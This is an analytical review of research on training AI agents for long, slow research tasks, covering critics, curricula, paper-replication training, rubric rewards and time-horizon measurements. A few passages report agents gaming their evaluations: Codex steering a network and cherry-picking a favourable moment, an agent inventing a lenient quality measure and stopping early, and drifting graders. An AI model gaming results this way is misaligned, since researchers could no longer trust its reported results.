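A system from Meta tests critics on research tasks. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, describe MIRA, which separates choosing an investigation from carrying it out. It repeats the following steps, up to 20 times per episode:

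1. A fixed procedure selects relevant evidence from a stored record of the project, which includes code, results and notes.
2. The policy reads this evidence, reasons about it, and either stops or writes a work order with an objective, an approach and criteria for success.
3. A separate agent, the executor, carries out the order. It starts with an empty context, and its work may include many tool calls and experiments.
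4. The executor adds its results to the record.

For training purposes, the decision in step 2 is the action, and the executor's work in steps 3 and 4 is part of the environment's response. Training adjusts only the text of the decision, including the reasoning before it. In 400 training episodes, this text made up 25.8% of the tokens written by the policy and the executor. Credit assignment therefore means judging at most 20 decisions instead of a long run of code and commands. However, the executor never improves, and neither the policy nor the critic can use evidence that the fixed procedure leaves out.

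The separation helps even without training. On a set of 30 olympiad-level proofs, GPT-5.5 averaged 67.1% when it answered directly and 100% with MIRA. However, most of the gap closed when the researchers made the comparison systems write as many tokens as MIRA did. In a 48-hour attempt to improve a neural network design, GPT-6 Astra reached a final loss of 3.05 with MIRA and 3.23 in an ordinary coding-agent setup, compared with 3.27 for the original design, based on one run of each.

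For training, Samanta and colleagues convert every task's proxy measurement into a quality between 0 and 1. The reward for a decision is how much it raises the best quality so far. If quality goes from 0.2 to 0.5, falls to 0.4 and ends at 0.6, the rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.1. A failed experiment receives no penalty, and it gets part of the credit if it leads to a later gain.

The critic is a language model that reads the same evidence as the policy, along with the current best quality and the number of decisions left. The researchers prompt it to estimate how much further improvement to expect, with eleven lettered answers from 0.0 to 1.0. They then average the answers' values, weighted by the probability the model gives each letter. To train the critic, they convert the actual improvement into target probabilities. For example, an improvement of 0.37 becomes 30% on 0.3 and 70% on 0.4, which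 average to 0.37.

The MIRA-AC version uses one set of parameters as both policy and critic. The idea is that learning to forecast progress should also help the model choose what to do next.

The parameters change during an episode, so different versions of the critic may make predictions within the same episode. Suppose an old version values a state at 0.20 and a new version values it at 0.30. Without a correction, earlier decisions would lose 0.10 of credit just because the critic's estimate had changed. Samanta and colleagues record both predictions and remove the difference. An eight-week project would need a similar correction if training continued during the project.

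In MIRA, λ is 0.9975 for an episode of 20 decisions, close to the right-hand column of the table above. Even for the first decision, the actual return therefore gets at least 95% of the weight. The critic mostly supplies the expected score, and training waits for complete episodes. MIRA doesn't test learning before the result is known, the ability that makes critics most attractive for slow research.

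### How accurate were the critics?

Samanta and colleagues compared several designs on four kinds of task:

- symbolic regression, which means finding an equation that fits data
- discovering the laws of simulated physical worlds through experiments
- recovering which variables cause which others, from data and a few interventions
- improving neural network designs taken from 50 papers, with training on a single processor thread

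Each critic trained on 50 episodes and then forecast the remaining improvement in 50 others from different tasks. The researchers repeated this with five different splits of the data. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error.

The critic that made one forecast per decision had the lowest average error, 0.110 lower than a similar critic that made a forecast at every token. This difference is substantial on a scale from 0 to 1, and it supports treating the decision as the unit of credit, since there is little reason for a forecast to change halfway through a sentence.

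### What the policy learned from 100 episodes

The researchers then trained policies on 100 episodes from each kind of task and scored the final submissions with an evaluation that the agents couldn't see during research. The table gives counts out of 100. For network design, the count is the number of matched pairs in which the trained agent beat the untrained one, so 50 means no overall difference.

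| Reward in training | Critic | Symbolic regression | Physics | Causal discovery | Network design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 50 | 8 | 76 | – |
| Final pass/fail | Every token | 55 | 9 | 79 | 49 |
| Final pass/fail | Every decision, lettered answers | 58 | 9 | 82 | 43 |
| Final pass/fail | Shared with policy (MIRA-AC) | 65 | 6 | 56 | 49 |
| Proxy improvement | Every token | 55 | 6 | 63 | 49 |
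| Proxy improvement | Every decision, single number | 50 | 6 | 84 | 46 |
| Proxy improvement | Every decision, lettered answers | 59 | 8 | 76 | 53 |
| Proxy improvement | Shared with policy (MIRA-AC) | 60 | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Proxy improvement, no causal-discovery episodes | Shared with policy (MIRA-AC) | 63 | 10 | 84 | 55 |

The policy in the last row trained on 300 episodes, 100 from each of the other three kinds of task.

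Samanta and colleagues ran each training configuration once, so nobody knows how much the number of solved tasks would vary between runs. Chance also affects the evaluation. If the tasks were independent, two equally good agents that each solve about half of them would typically differ by around 7 tasks. The rise from 50 to 60 in symbolic regression isn't much larger than that, and chance would often produce a larger change than the rise from 8 to 10 in physics. The clearest change is the fall in causal discovery, from 76 to 48, which is about four times the typical difference.

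A misleading proxy can't explain this failure, because in causal discovery the proxy measures the errors left in the agent's graph of causes, and the final evaluation checks that graph against the same answer. The failure was also narrower than it looks, since a task counts as solved only if the graph is perfect. On average, the failed policy's graphs still had 91% fewer errors than an empty graph, compared with 97% fewer for the untrained agent.

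Sharing parameters is a more likely cause. With a final pass/fail reward, the shared model also did badly at causal discovery, solving 56. In all five runs with a separate critic, the policy solved between 63 and 84. Training the critic may have damaged the shared model's ability to choose investigations. But the shared model in the last row solved 84, so sharing isn't always harmful. That model began with a critic trained on all four kinds of task, while the failed one began with a critic trained only on causal discovery. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

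The table gives little support to the idea that proxy rewards are necessary. With a critic at every token, the final pass/fail reward matched or beat the proxy reward on all four kinds of task, and pass/fail training produced the highest count for symbolic regression. Every trained policy used a critic of some kind, so the experiment can't show that critics work better than group-relative training.

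The evidence for training is stronger in head-to-head comparisons than in the solved counts. In physics, the policy trained across tasks got the higher final score in 65 of 100 matched pairs, compared with 26 for the untrained agent. In symbolic regression, the split was 58 to 32. Many of the physics gains came from partly recovering a law, which doesn't count as solved.

Part of the improvement may come from persistence. A language model that compared the records found that the untrained agent stopped too early in 27% of physics episodes and the trained agent in 6%. In symbolic regression, the software forced the trained agent to continue after an incomplete step in 57 episodes, compared with 17 for the untrained agent, which gave the trained agent more chances to find an answer. The three scientific environments used the same tasks for training and evaluation, so the results show that the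 agent got better at fresh attempts on familiar tasks, but not how it would do on new ones.

In the records, the agent also appears to work differently after training. It ran a test that distinguished competing ideas in 28.0% of episodes, up from 16.8%, and kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea in 18.8%, down from 33.5%. In one physics task, the trained agent varied a single property of one particle and found that its force law was wrong. The trained agent scored 1.000 on the task, and the untrained agent scored 0.005.

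The same habit made the agent fail another task. It had already found an inverse-square law but decided to collect more varied data to raise a visible quality score. Six rounds of experiments raised that score by 0.006. The agent used all 15 rounds and got 0.00085 in the final evaluation, while the untrained agent checked the law and got 1.000.

MIRA used few episodes for a language-model agent. The policy trained across tasks made 49 updates from 300 episodes, about six per update, whereas the repository-building runs of Wang and colleagues used 512. Six unrelated projects are enough for an update because a critic supplies the expected score. The 300 episodes don't include the earlier ones that trained the critic.

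### Can a critic learn from a few finished projects?

The main objection to critics is that they must learn from the results of earlier episodes, so they seem to need the data that slow research lacks. In the eight-week example, the developers finish 52 runs a year and can expect two or three successes. From those alone, a critic could learn little more than that about 5% of proposals succeed. As in the earlier example, such a critic gives no useful credit to the decisions before the launch.

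Each finished project supplies several training examples, one for each decision, but they all share the same outcome. Twenty states from one successful run show what success looked like in one case, so they are much less informative than 20 separate projects.

Temporal-difference learning offers a better answer, because the critic can learn different parts of the forecast from different data. Take the pilot from the previous section, where about 30% of proposals that pass go on to succeed at full scale, compared with about 1% of those that fail it. Suppose one kind of proposal passes the pilot 40% of the time. Its value is

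$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.01 \approx 0.13$$

The developers can learn the 40% from one-day pilots, which they can run by the hundred. Only the 30% and the 1% require full-scale results. If they spent all 52 runs on proposals that passed, they could expect about 16 successes and estimate the 30% to within roughly 12 percentage points. They would still be relying on the pilot as a surrogate. If a kind of proposal does well in pilots but badly at full scale, the critic will overrate it until enough full-scale runs reveal the problem.

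Developers could also train the critic on old projects, including those run by people, because their results already exist. But a critic trained on human work learns to predict how a project turns out when a human finishes it, and the agent may do better or worse from the same point.

The remaining option is to learn from other kinds of research, and MIRA provides direct evidence on this. Samanta and colleagues trained a critic on three kinds of task and tested it on the fourth. Even before it had seen any episodes of the new kind, it forecast better than critics trained on one other kind of task or on none. After training on five new episodes, its error was 0.053 lower than that of a critic trained only on those five. The advantage remained at every amount of new data they tried, up to 50 episodes. Developers with very few finished projects are in the same situation, and this result is the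 best available reply to the objection.

It is less certain what the critic transferred. Its prompt included the current best quality and the number of decisions left. Because the reward counts only new improvement, the remaining return can never exceed 1 minus the current quality, and it can only shrink as an episode goes on. A critic could learn how quickly it usually shrinks without learning to recognise a promising investigation. It would be useful to compare the critic with a formula that uses only the current quality and the number of decisions left. If the formula forecast the return nearly as well, little scientific judgement would have transferred.

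The success on causal discovery after training only on other tasks is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the policy's parameters came from a critic trained on causal-discovery episodes. The rise from 76 to 84 is also small enough to be due to chance.

The four kinds of task resemble each other much more than they resemble the eight-week run. They use the same software and the same limit of 20 decisions, and each gives the trainers a new proxy measurement after every investigation. Samanta and colleagues say they haven't tested investigations that last hours or days, and they expect stale policies and conflicts between the critic's and the policy's updates to matter more at that length. A stricter test would be to train a critic on projects that finish within a day and check whether it can forecast the results of projects that take weeks.

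## Training on shorter tasks

If a critic can learn from projects that finish within a day, the research agent might too. Developers would train it mostly on short tasks and keep their eight-week runs for testing it and for teaching it what it can learn only from full-scale projects. This would avoid most of the waiting, provided that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

### Why long tasks look so expensive

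Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one that changes the world on a very large scale. Her estimate depends heavily on the *effective horizon length*, which is how much data it takes, on average, to tell whether a change to the model makes it better or worse. In slightly simplified notation, her formula is

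$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", roughly a second of work at human speed. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The last term, with constants K and α, gives the number of horizons needed for training, which grows with model size.

Cotra's central estimate for F is about 10¹⁶. Suppose, for illustration, that training requires 10¹⁵ horizons. Training then takes 10³¹ operations if the horizon is one second, and 2.6 × 10³⁷ if it is a month (2.6 million seconds). Cotra's median estimates range from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ operations, depending on the horizon. She considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

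The formula counts only the model's own computation, so, like Ord's figures per token, it leaves out the full-scale pretraining run in the eight-week example. Cotra also expected that trainers would have to run a long-horizon model much faster than human speed, because training would otherwise take too long. Running the model faster would not make a clinical trial finish sooner.

She also didn't assume that every long job has a long horizon. A customer service call lasts minutes, but a model can learn much of what it needs for the call, such as writing idiomatic English, almost word by word. She thought short-horizon training could probably automate or speed up more than 5% of human labour, including some of the work of research assistants. She argued for longer horizons on the grounds that a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting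 years.

Pablo Villalobos replied to this approach in Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*. If feedback on running a company takes months or years, the task's horizon could be up to eight orders of magnitude longer than that of balancing a pole by hand. But people probably learn much of how to run a company from feedback that arrives far sooner. Trainers can likewise start with easier versions of a task (a *curriculum*) or transfer skills from a different task. Most of the computation then goes into short tasks, so a calculation based on the long task's horizon overestimates the total.

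The saving could be very large. Suppose an agent needed 10,000 results to learn from full-scale runs alone. At 56 days each, those runs would take 560,000 days of running time in total. If 10,000 one-day pilots could teach it everything except what 100 full-scale runs add, the total would fall to 15,600 days, or 97% less. (These numbers are invented too.)

Villalobos calls his conclusion weak. He thinks the link between horizon and computation may well hold when trainers use neither curricula nor transfer, partly because longer horizons make policy gradients noisier. Measuring a task's horizon is also difficult, and he expects models will need at least some training on long tasks. His reply shows that Cotra's formula can't rule out training models for long research with little compute, but leaves open how far skills transfer.

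### What has to carry over

The case for training on shorter tasks rests on four claims:

- Short tasks exercise the skills that long research needs.
- An agent that improves at short tasks also improves at longer ones it hasn't practised.
- The improvement extends to unfamiliar subjects.
- The agent can learn whatever remains from the few long projects that its trainers can afford.

Patel doubts that skill from replayable tasks will carry over far enough to long projects. This doubt is most convincing when a long project contains something that short tasks lack. For example, an hour-long task can teach an agent to compare its result with a fair baseline, but not when to abandon a project after three disappointing weeks, because that decision never comes up.

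Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time, but 500 steps less than 1% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that has learned to notice and repair its mistakes, as researchers do. But a skill that looks nearly perfect on short tasks may still not be good enough for long ones.

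To isolate transfer, a study has to test the same model before and after training, using tasks longer than its training tasks or about different subjects. A newer model's success on longer tasks is weaker evidence of transfer, because its developers usually also changed the data, the model's size and the surrounding software.

### Chaining short problems together

Trainers can create long tasks cheaply by joining short ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, chained problems from GSM8K, the school maths collection, so that each answer became an input to the next problem. One of their examples has three links:

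1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. She earns $10.
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the first answer, or $100. She has half the money, and her relatives give her $45, so she needs another $5.
3. James writes a letter to each of two friends twice a week. The number of pages in each letter is the second answer, so he writes 1,040 pages a year.

The model receives all three problems at once and earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. Because the trainers know the answer to every short problem, they can build chains of any length without labelling anything new.

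Before training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of two-link chains and 56.7% of three-link chains. It actually solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the probability that everything is still correct after step j as

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σ_j measures how reliably the model handles what a chain of that length adds, such as keeping track of earlier answers. For the second link, the figures above give a σ of about 0.51, so chaining two problems cost the model almost half of the successes that independent errors would predict.

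The model trained for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two problems, and so on up to chains of five. Training in stages makes it possible to test the model on chains one problem longer than any it has practised.

| Links in the chain | Before training | After training only on shorter chains | Best result with the full curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
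| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

Practice at carrying results forward transferred to longer chains much better than practice at the individual steps did. Training on single problems produced less than a fifth of the eventual gain on two-link chains. After practising shorter chains, but before seeing any with four links, the model had made about three-quarters of its eventual gain on four-link chains. For five-link chains, the equivalent share was about nine-tenths.

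The transfer also makes the next stage easier to train. If every five-link problem were equally hard, about 75% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success at a 3.6% success rate, compared with about 46% at 9.2%. Training only on five-link chains produced no gain on long chains, and neither did a random mix of lengths with the same amount of computation. *R-Horizon* (2025) similarly joins existing problems to train reasoning models.

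A bigger jump in length is much harder. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned by imitation to complete every four-step task in a test. It then completed 25% of eight-step tasks, up from none before training, but still completed no 16-step tasks. Even with a correct record of the earlier steps, its accuracy past the fourth step was 68.8% on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on 16-step tasks. The longer tasks also produced more and larger files to keep track of, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the drop.

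Chaining adds steps to a task but almost no waiting time. It also gives the model the sub-problems in the right order. A research agent has to work out the sub-problems itself, and it may discover halfway through that it chose the wrong ones.

### Raising the time limit in stages

Trainers can also stop the agent early on a long task, score whatever it has finished, and raise the time limit as training goes on. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) introduced an earlier method of this kind. The method worked well in familiar environments, but the paper names adapting to new environments and tools as a key challenge.

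In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reproducing machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, which can take more than 12 hours. Published papers suit this purpose because scientists have already done the research, whereas TEV's trainers had to generate a hidden answer for each task.

A system called Research-Factory builds the tasks automatically:

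1. A search agent collects papers from the past five years of leading machine-learning conferences.
2. A filter keeps papers that meet a standard for quality and impact.
3. The system blocks access to each paper's official code, so the agent can't copy it.
4. A second agent reads both the paper and the official code, then writes a rubric for grading reproductions.

Liu and colleagues first trained a model with 106 billion parameters to imitate successful attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These attempts were too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the paper at the start of every piece. Then they used reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and six hours. When time ran out, an open model graded the unfinished code against the rubric, and that grade became the reward.

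They tested each stage on PaperBench, a collection of 20 papers with rubrics that the original authors helped to write.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score | Gain over the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 | – |
| Imitating long attempts | 55.9 | +17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, up to 2 hours | 57.3 | +1.4 |
| Up to 4 hours | 58.7 | +1.4 |
| Up to 6 hours | 62.6 | +3.9 |

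Imitation produced almost three-quarters of the total gain, but it depended on a stronger model that could already do the task (Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.8). For research that no existing model can do, there would be no successful attempts to imitate. The gains from reinforcement learning are hard to attribute to the longer time limits, because each stage also added more training. A fair comparison would give another copy of the model the same amount of training with a fixed time limit.

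KLong's training was tailored to PaperBench, so other benchmarks are a better test of transfer. The next table compares the model just before and just after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 304 of 500 | 314 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 7 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| SEC-bench (software security) | 15 of 300 | 23 of 300 |

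All three results improved, but each improvement is small enough to be due to chance. Both versions produced a valid score in 12 of 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, and the trained version did better in eight of those 12 and worse in four. This comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning, which looks small outside paper reproduction.

Stopping an agent early can also bring back the bias towards quick experiments. With a two-hour limit, the agent never gets a reward for a three-hour experiment, so it may learn to avoid such experiments and then have to unlearn the habit when the limit rises.

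In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised a limit on actions instead of time. Their 9-billion-parameter agent answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images. It could use tools for 25 turns during the first five training steps, 50 turns during the next ten and 75 turns after that. The early limit shortened the time needed to generate attempts, which was 14.8 minutes per step during the first five steps and 25.3 minutes on average afterwards.

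As the turn limit rose, the agent's score on unseen questions improved. In a separate run with a limit of 75 turns from the start, the score was no better at first and then declined. Tai and colleagues take this as support for raising the limit gradually. But a stronger model also guided the agent throughout that run, whereas in the main run the guidance stopped after five steps. The score also declined in another run with prolonged guidance and a limit of only 25 turns, so the guidance may have caused the decline.

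The average number of tool calls in the main run rose only from 14.3 to 21.7, below even the first limit, so the higher limits could have directly affected only unusually long attempts. Incorrect attempts also used more tool calls than correct ones, so extra tool calls often went into searches that failed.

### Replicating one figure in an hour

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) made replication tasks much shorter by asking for a single figure instead of a whole paper. The collection, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, a model finds a figure that reports results and deletes it from the paper. The agent gets the rest of the paper, internet access, one-seventh of a GPU and 60 minutes to produce the missing figure.

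Many of the original experiments needed far more computation than the agent has, so it has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim, as a good pilot study does. This makes Replica closer to research than a task in which the agent only follows instructions.

The agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that plans the work and delegates most of the coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. A separate copy of Codex then spends ten minutes inspecting the finished work, with access to the original figure, and scores five things:

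- how closely the new figure matches the original
- whether the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed instructions and avoided cheating

The reward was the average of the five scores over three judgments. The judge also estimated how much each turn contributed, and the trainers weighted the turns accordingly. Training used group-relative advantages, with eight attempts at each of ten tasks per update. The time limit was initially 30 minutes and was later raised to an hour.

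Falck and colleagues report measurements from as late as step 461, by which point the agent would have made about 37,000 attempts. If each round took an hour, 461 consecutive rounds would take less than three weeks, not counting grading and updates. With eight-week experiments, the same number of rounds would take about 71 years.

The 242 training tasks came from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and materials research. Before training, the Qwen model was the weakest agent tested, even though it could use Codex too. After training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 60% of the test tasks and 73% of the training tasks. Rewriting Codex's instructions over 24 rounds barely improved its score, so Faraday's advantage probably doesn't come from a better prompt.

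This is the clearest evidence here that training on short research tasks transfers to new subjects, because the software was the same before and after training and the test papers came from other fields. But the fields are fairly close, since the test papers also describe computer experiments that mostly involve machine learning. The test tasks lasted an hour, so this comparison doesn't measure transfer to longer work.

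The judge is another source of uncertainty. The same kind of judge scored both training and testing, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. When human experts ranked attempts, they agreed only weakly with the judge, with a correlation of 0.19 where 1 is perfect agreement, though two experts agreed with each other at only 0.30. These tasks were also unusually hard to rank, because Falck and colleagues had picked ones on which two automated judges disagreed. Another comparison used 41 cases in which the judge had already given Faraday a large advantage, and experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of them. This supports the judge's strongest verdicts but doesn't show that people prefer Faraday on average.

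Individual attempts suggest what the agent learned. One paper showed that a type of neural network could learn to produce precisely timed signals. When training failed at first, Faraday's coding tool tried to build the network by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network, as the experiment required. Codex, working alone, steered the network towards the desired signal, then picked a favourable moment from the training run. Falck and colleagues chose their examples from the tasks on which Faraday had its largest lead, so they show its best work.

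Falck and colleagues also tested Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 on eight longer tasks, giving each agent up to eight hours and eight powerful GPUs to replicate a figure at full scale. Faraday scored higher on average and did better on five of the eight tasks. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five 36% of the time. The comparison also leaves out the untrained Qwen model, so it can't show how much of Faraday's performance on these longer tasks came from its training. Falck and colleagues add that they hadn't checked the judge against human ratings for such large experiments.

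Even when replication works perfectly, it leaves out part of research, because published papers mostly report ideas that succeeded. An agent that practises on them can usually assume there is a result to find. As with TEV's tasks, trainers could add cases where the hypothesis is false, such as claims that later work refuted.

### What happens over longer periods

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, report limited evidence of transfer to 12-hour research tasks. They built 1,535 command-line tasks and lengthened many of them by adding requirements that depended on earlier results. An independent agent tried each draft task, which revealed cases where the hard part was already done in the supplied files. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate 2,852 attempts, which averaged 53 turns.

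On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model's success rate rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. Its pass rate also rose from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation that is less similar to the training tasks. Both comparisons use the same model before and after training, so they isolate transfer from the new examples as a whole, but they don't show that the examples' length was responsible. Showing that would require a comparison with equally good short examples from the same teacher.

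In one of the 12-hour cases, the model had to combine three-dimensional scans taken from several viewpoints. The untrained version invented its own measure of quality, scored high on it and stopped after 12.1 minutes. But the measure compared the result with only one view, so it could miss surfaces visible from the others. The trained version kept working, left out one view at a time, and used the resulting errors to improve its method. Its score on a hidden test was 27% higher.

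The trained model had learned not to accept an easy success too readily, a habit that long research needs. A single case can't show how often this happens, though, and persistence isn't always useful. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that learned to continue for too long. On one easy task, a model trained on shorter examples succeeded in five of eight attempts. One trained on examples up to twice as long succeeded in three, and its attempts took nearly twice as many turns. On another easy task, a model trained on the longer examples often produced a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem.

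Broader measurements show that AI systems now handle much longer tasks than they used to, but don't isolate the reason. METR, the organisation whose tests Ord used, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's figures rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

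These figures give some reason to think that training on short tasks transfers to longer ones, because most published training episodes last only minutes. But METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and an agent may finish a 16-hour task much faster. Developers may also have trained on long tasks without publishing the details. A task that takes a person two working days still involves far less waiting than an eight-week experiment.

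OpenAI reports that its agents completed 13% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without human help in March 2026 and 35% in October. It also released new models during those months, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on shorter tasks.

*Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, published by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues in July 2026, describes the hardest test. Agents had six days to work on questions from two research papers that hadn't yet been published, so they couldn't look up the answers. They handled the engineering themselves, but the original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents wrote.

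Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the study doesn't compare a model before and after training on short tasks. It does suggest that an agent can do skilled engineering for several days and still lack enough scientific judgement. Faraday practises some of that judgement when it decides how to shrink an experiment without losing its purpose. But each of its tasks starts from a claim that other scientists chose to investigate, so it never has to decide which question is worth weeks of work.

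## Ratings of research progress by people and by models

Scientists usually judge a project before the final results are in. A supervisor reading a student's plan can notice a missing control experiment or question a weak line of work. The developers in the eight-week example could turn judgements like these into rewards. If a reviewer needs an hour to read a proposal, the agent could learn from the rating that day, provided the reviewer judges accurately enough.

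A rater may be answering any of three questions:

- *Did the agent do this step correctly?* For example, did it compare its new data mix with a baseline that used the same amount of computation?
- *Is the project going well?* Given the pilot, how likely is the proposal to hold up at full scale?
- *Will the result matter?* If the proposal works, will other developers want to use it?

A rater can often answer the first question by inspecting the work. The other two require forecasts, and trainers can tell whether a rater forecasts well only by comparing the ratings with later results.

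Ratings used to train an agent have to be higher for proposals that later succeed than for those that fail. If 5% of proposals succeed, a reviewer who gave every proposal a 5% chance would be right about the overall success rate, but the agent would learn nothing from identical scores.

### Rewarding steps or outcomes

Rewarding correct steps became prominent with work on mathematics. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credit Uesato and colleagues (2022) with proposing step-by-step supervision, in a paper on maths word problems, and Lightman and colleagues (2023) with developing it. A step reward shows where a solution went wrong, and it gives no credit for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning. An outcome reward doesn't require anyone to understand the solution, so the model can find methods that no rater would have thought of.

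Developers have since used both outcomes and step ratings in training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from outcomes, because software could check its answers. Other researchers rated steps automatically, based on what happened after each one. For longer tasks, rewards in TEV were based on progress measured at every turn, and Faraday's trainers had a judge estimate how much each turn contributed.

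Step ratings have an obvious limit in research: an agent can carry out every step of a pointless project correctly.

### How a rating becomes a reward

Raters may disagree about what seven out of ten means, so trainers often ask which of two pieces of work is better. They then train a *reward model*, which gives each piece of work a score r, to predict these choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers plan A to plan B is

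$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If plans A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The model can then score new plans without a human rater.

One problem is that the reward model learns whatever influenced the raters' choices, which may include a plan's length or confident tone.

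A rubric, like the ones that KLong's and Faraday's trainers used, makes the criteria explicit, but writing good criteria by hand takes a lot of expert time. For example, ResearchRubrics, a test that the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* uses, has 101 tasks with 20 to 43 expert-written criteria each.

### Rubrics for research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had language models extract the criteria from published papers. Their method has five steps:

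1. A model reads a paper and describes the goal and constraints that its authors started with.
2. It lists 15 features that a valid plan must have, and a second model keeps the best ten.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B grades the plan, using the rubric and a summary of the paper's own solution. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also avoids seven general faults, such as vagueness and unnecessary cost.
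5. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan is too long. Training compares eight plans for each goal.

In one example, the goal is to improve the instructions that language models read when they use software tools. The rubric requires, among other things, that the method run without manual work and determine automatically when to stop revising. A model can usefully grade its own plans here because checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing the plan.

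Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair of plans, and each expert had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
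| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that training improved the plans, as judged by the experts, since the same model wrote one set before training and the other after. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. The average score rose more modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

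The skill also seems fairly general. Training on medical papers improved plans for machine-learning goals by 15%, as rated by a panel of language models.

However, nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% preference on likely results is a forecast. The experts also thought the trained model's plans were harder to carry out, which could be a serious drawback when each attempt takes eight weeks.

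The rubric score also depends on how much detail a plan contains. In tests with a smaller model, summaries of the papers' own solutions met only 24.1% of the criteria, while plans from the best trained version met 29.7%. Goel and colleagues attribute the summaries' lower score to important details left out by the model that wrote them. But the published solutions had presumably worked, so a higher rubric score doesn't necessarily mean a better research idea. The grader could also become too lenient as training continued. After about 120 steps, its marks kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

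### Advice while the agent works

Experts can also step in during a project. In *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had two people monitor Claude Sonnet 4 on 18 machine-learning research tasks, with time limits of up to 48 hours. These monitors gave the agent advice instead of ratings, for example by pointing out a mistake or suggesting a better strategy. They might check every ten minutes while the agent was writing a training script, but only every six hours during a long training run.

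Fu and colleagues then filtered out the agent's bad actions and trained another model, GLM-4.5, to imitate the rest. They tested it on 20 research tasks with a maximum score of 100.

| Training of GLM-4.5 | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.85 |
| Imitating attempts without human advice | 12.66 |
| Imitating attempts with human advice | 21.86 |

Human advice accounted for nearly all of the gain. The paper's abstract puts the benefit of human interaction at 28%, but these scores imply 73%. The model also learned to wait for jobs that took more than an hour, which any agent running slow experiments needs to do. The original GLM-4.5 waited 30 or 60 seconds at a time and stopped a program while it was still loading.

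The test probably overstates how well this training would transfer, because 10 of the 18 training tasks drew on the same papers as the test tasks, although the tasks differed. One test task, where the score rose from 22.90 to 75.69, also seems to account for about a quarter of the average gain.

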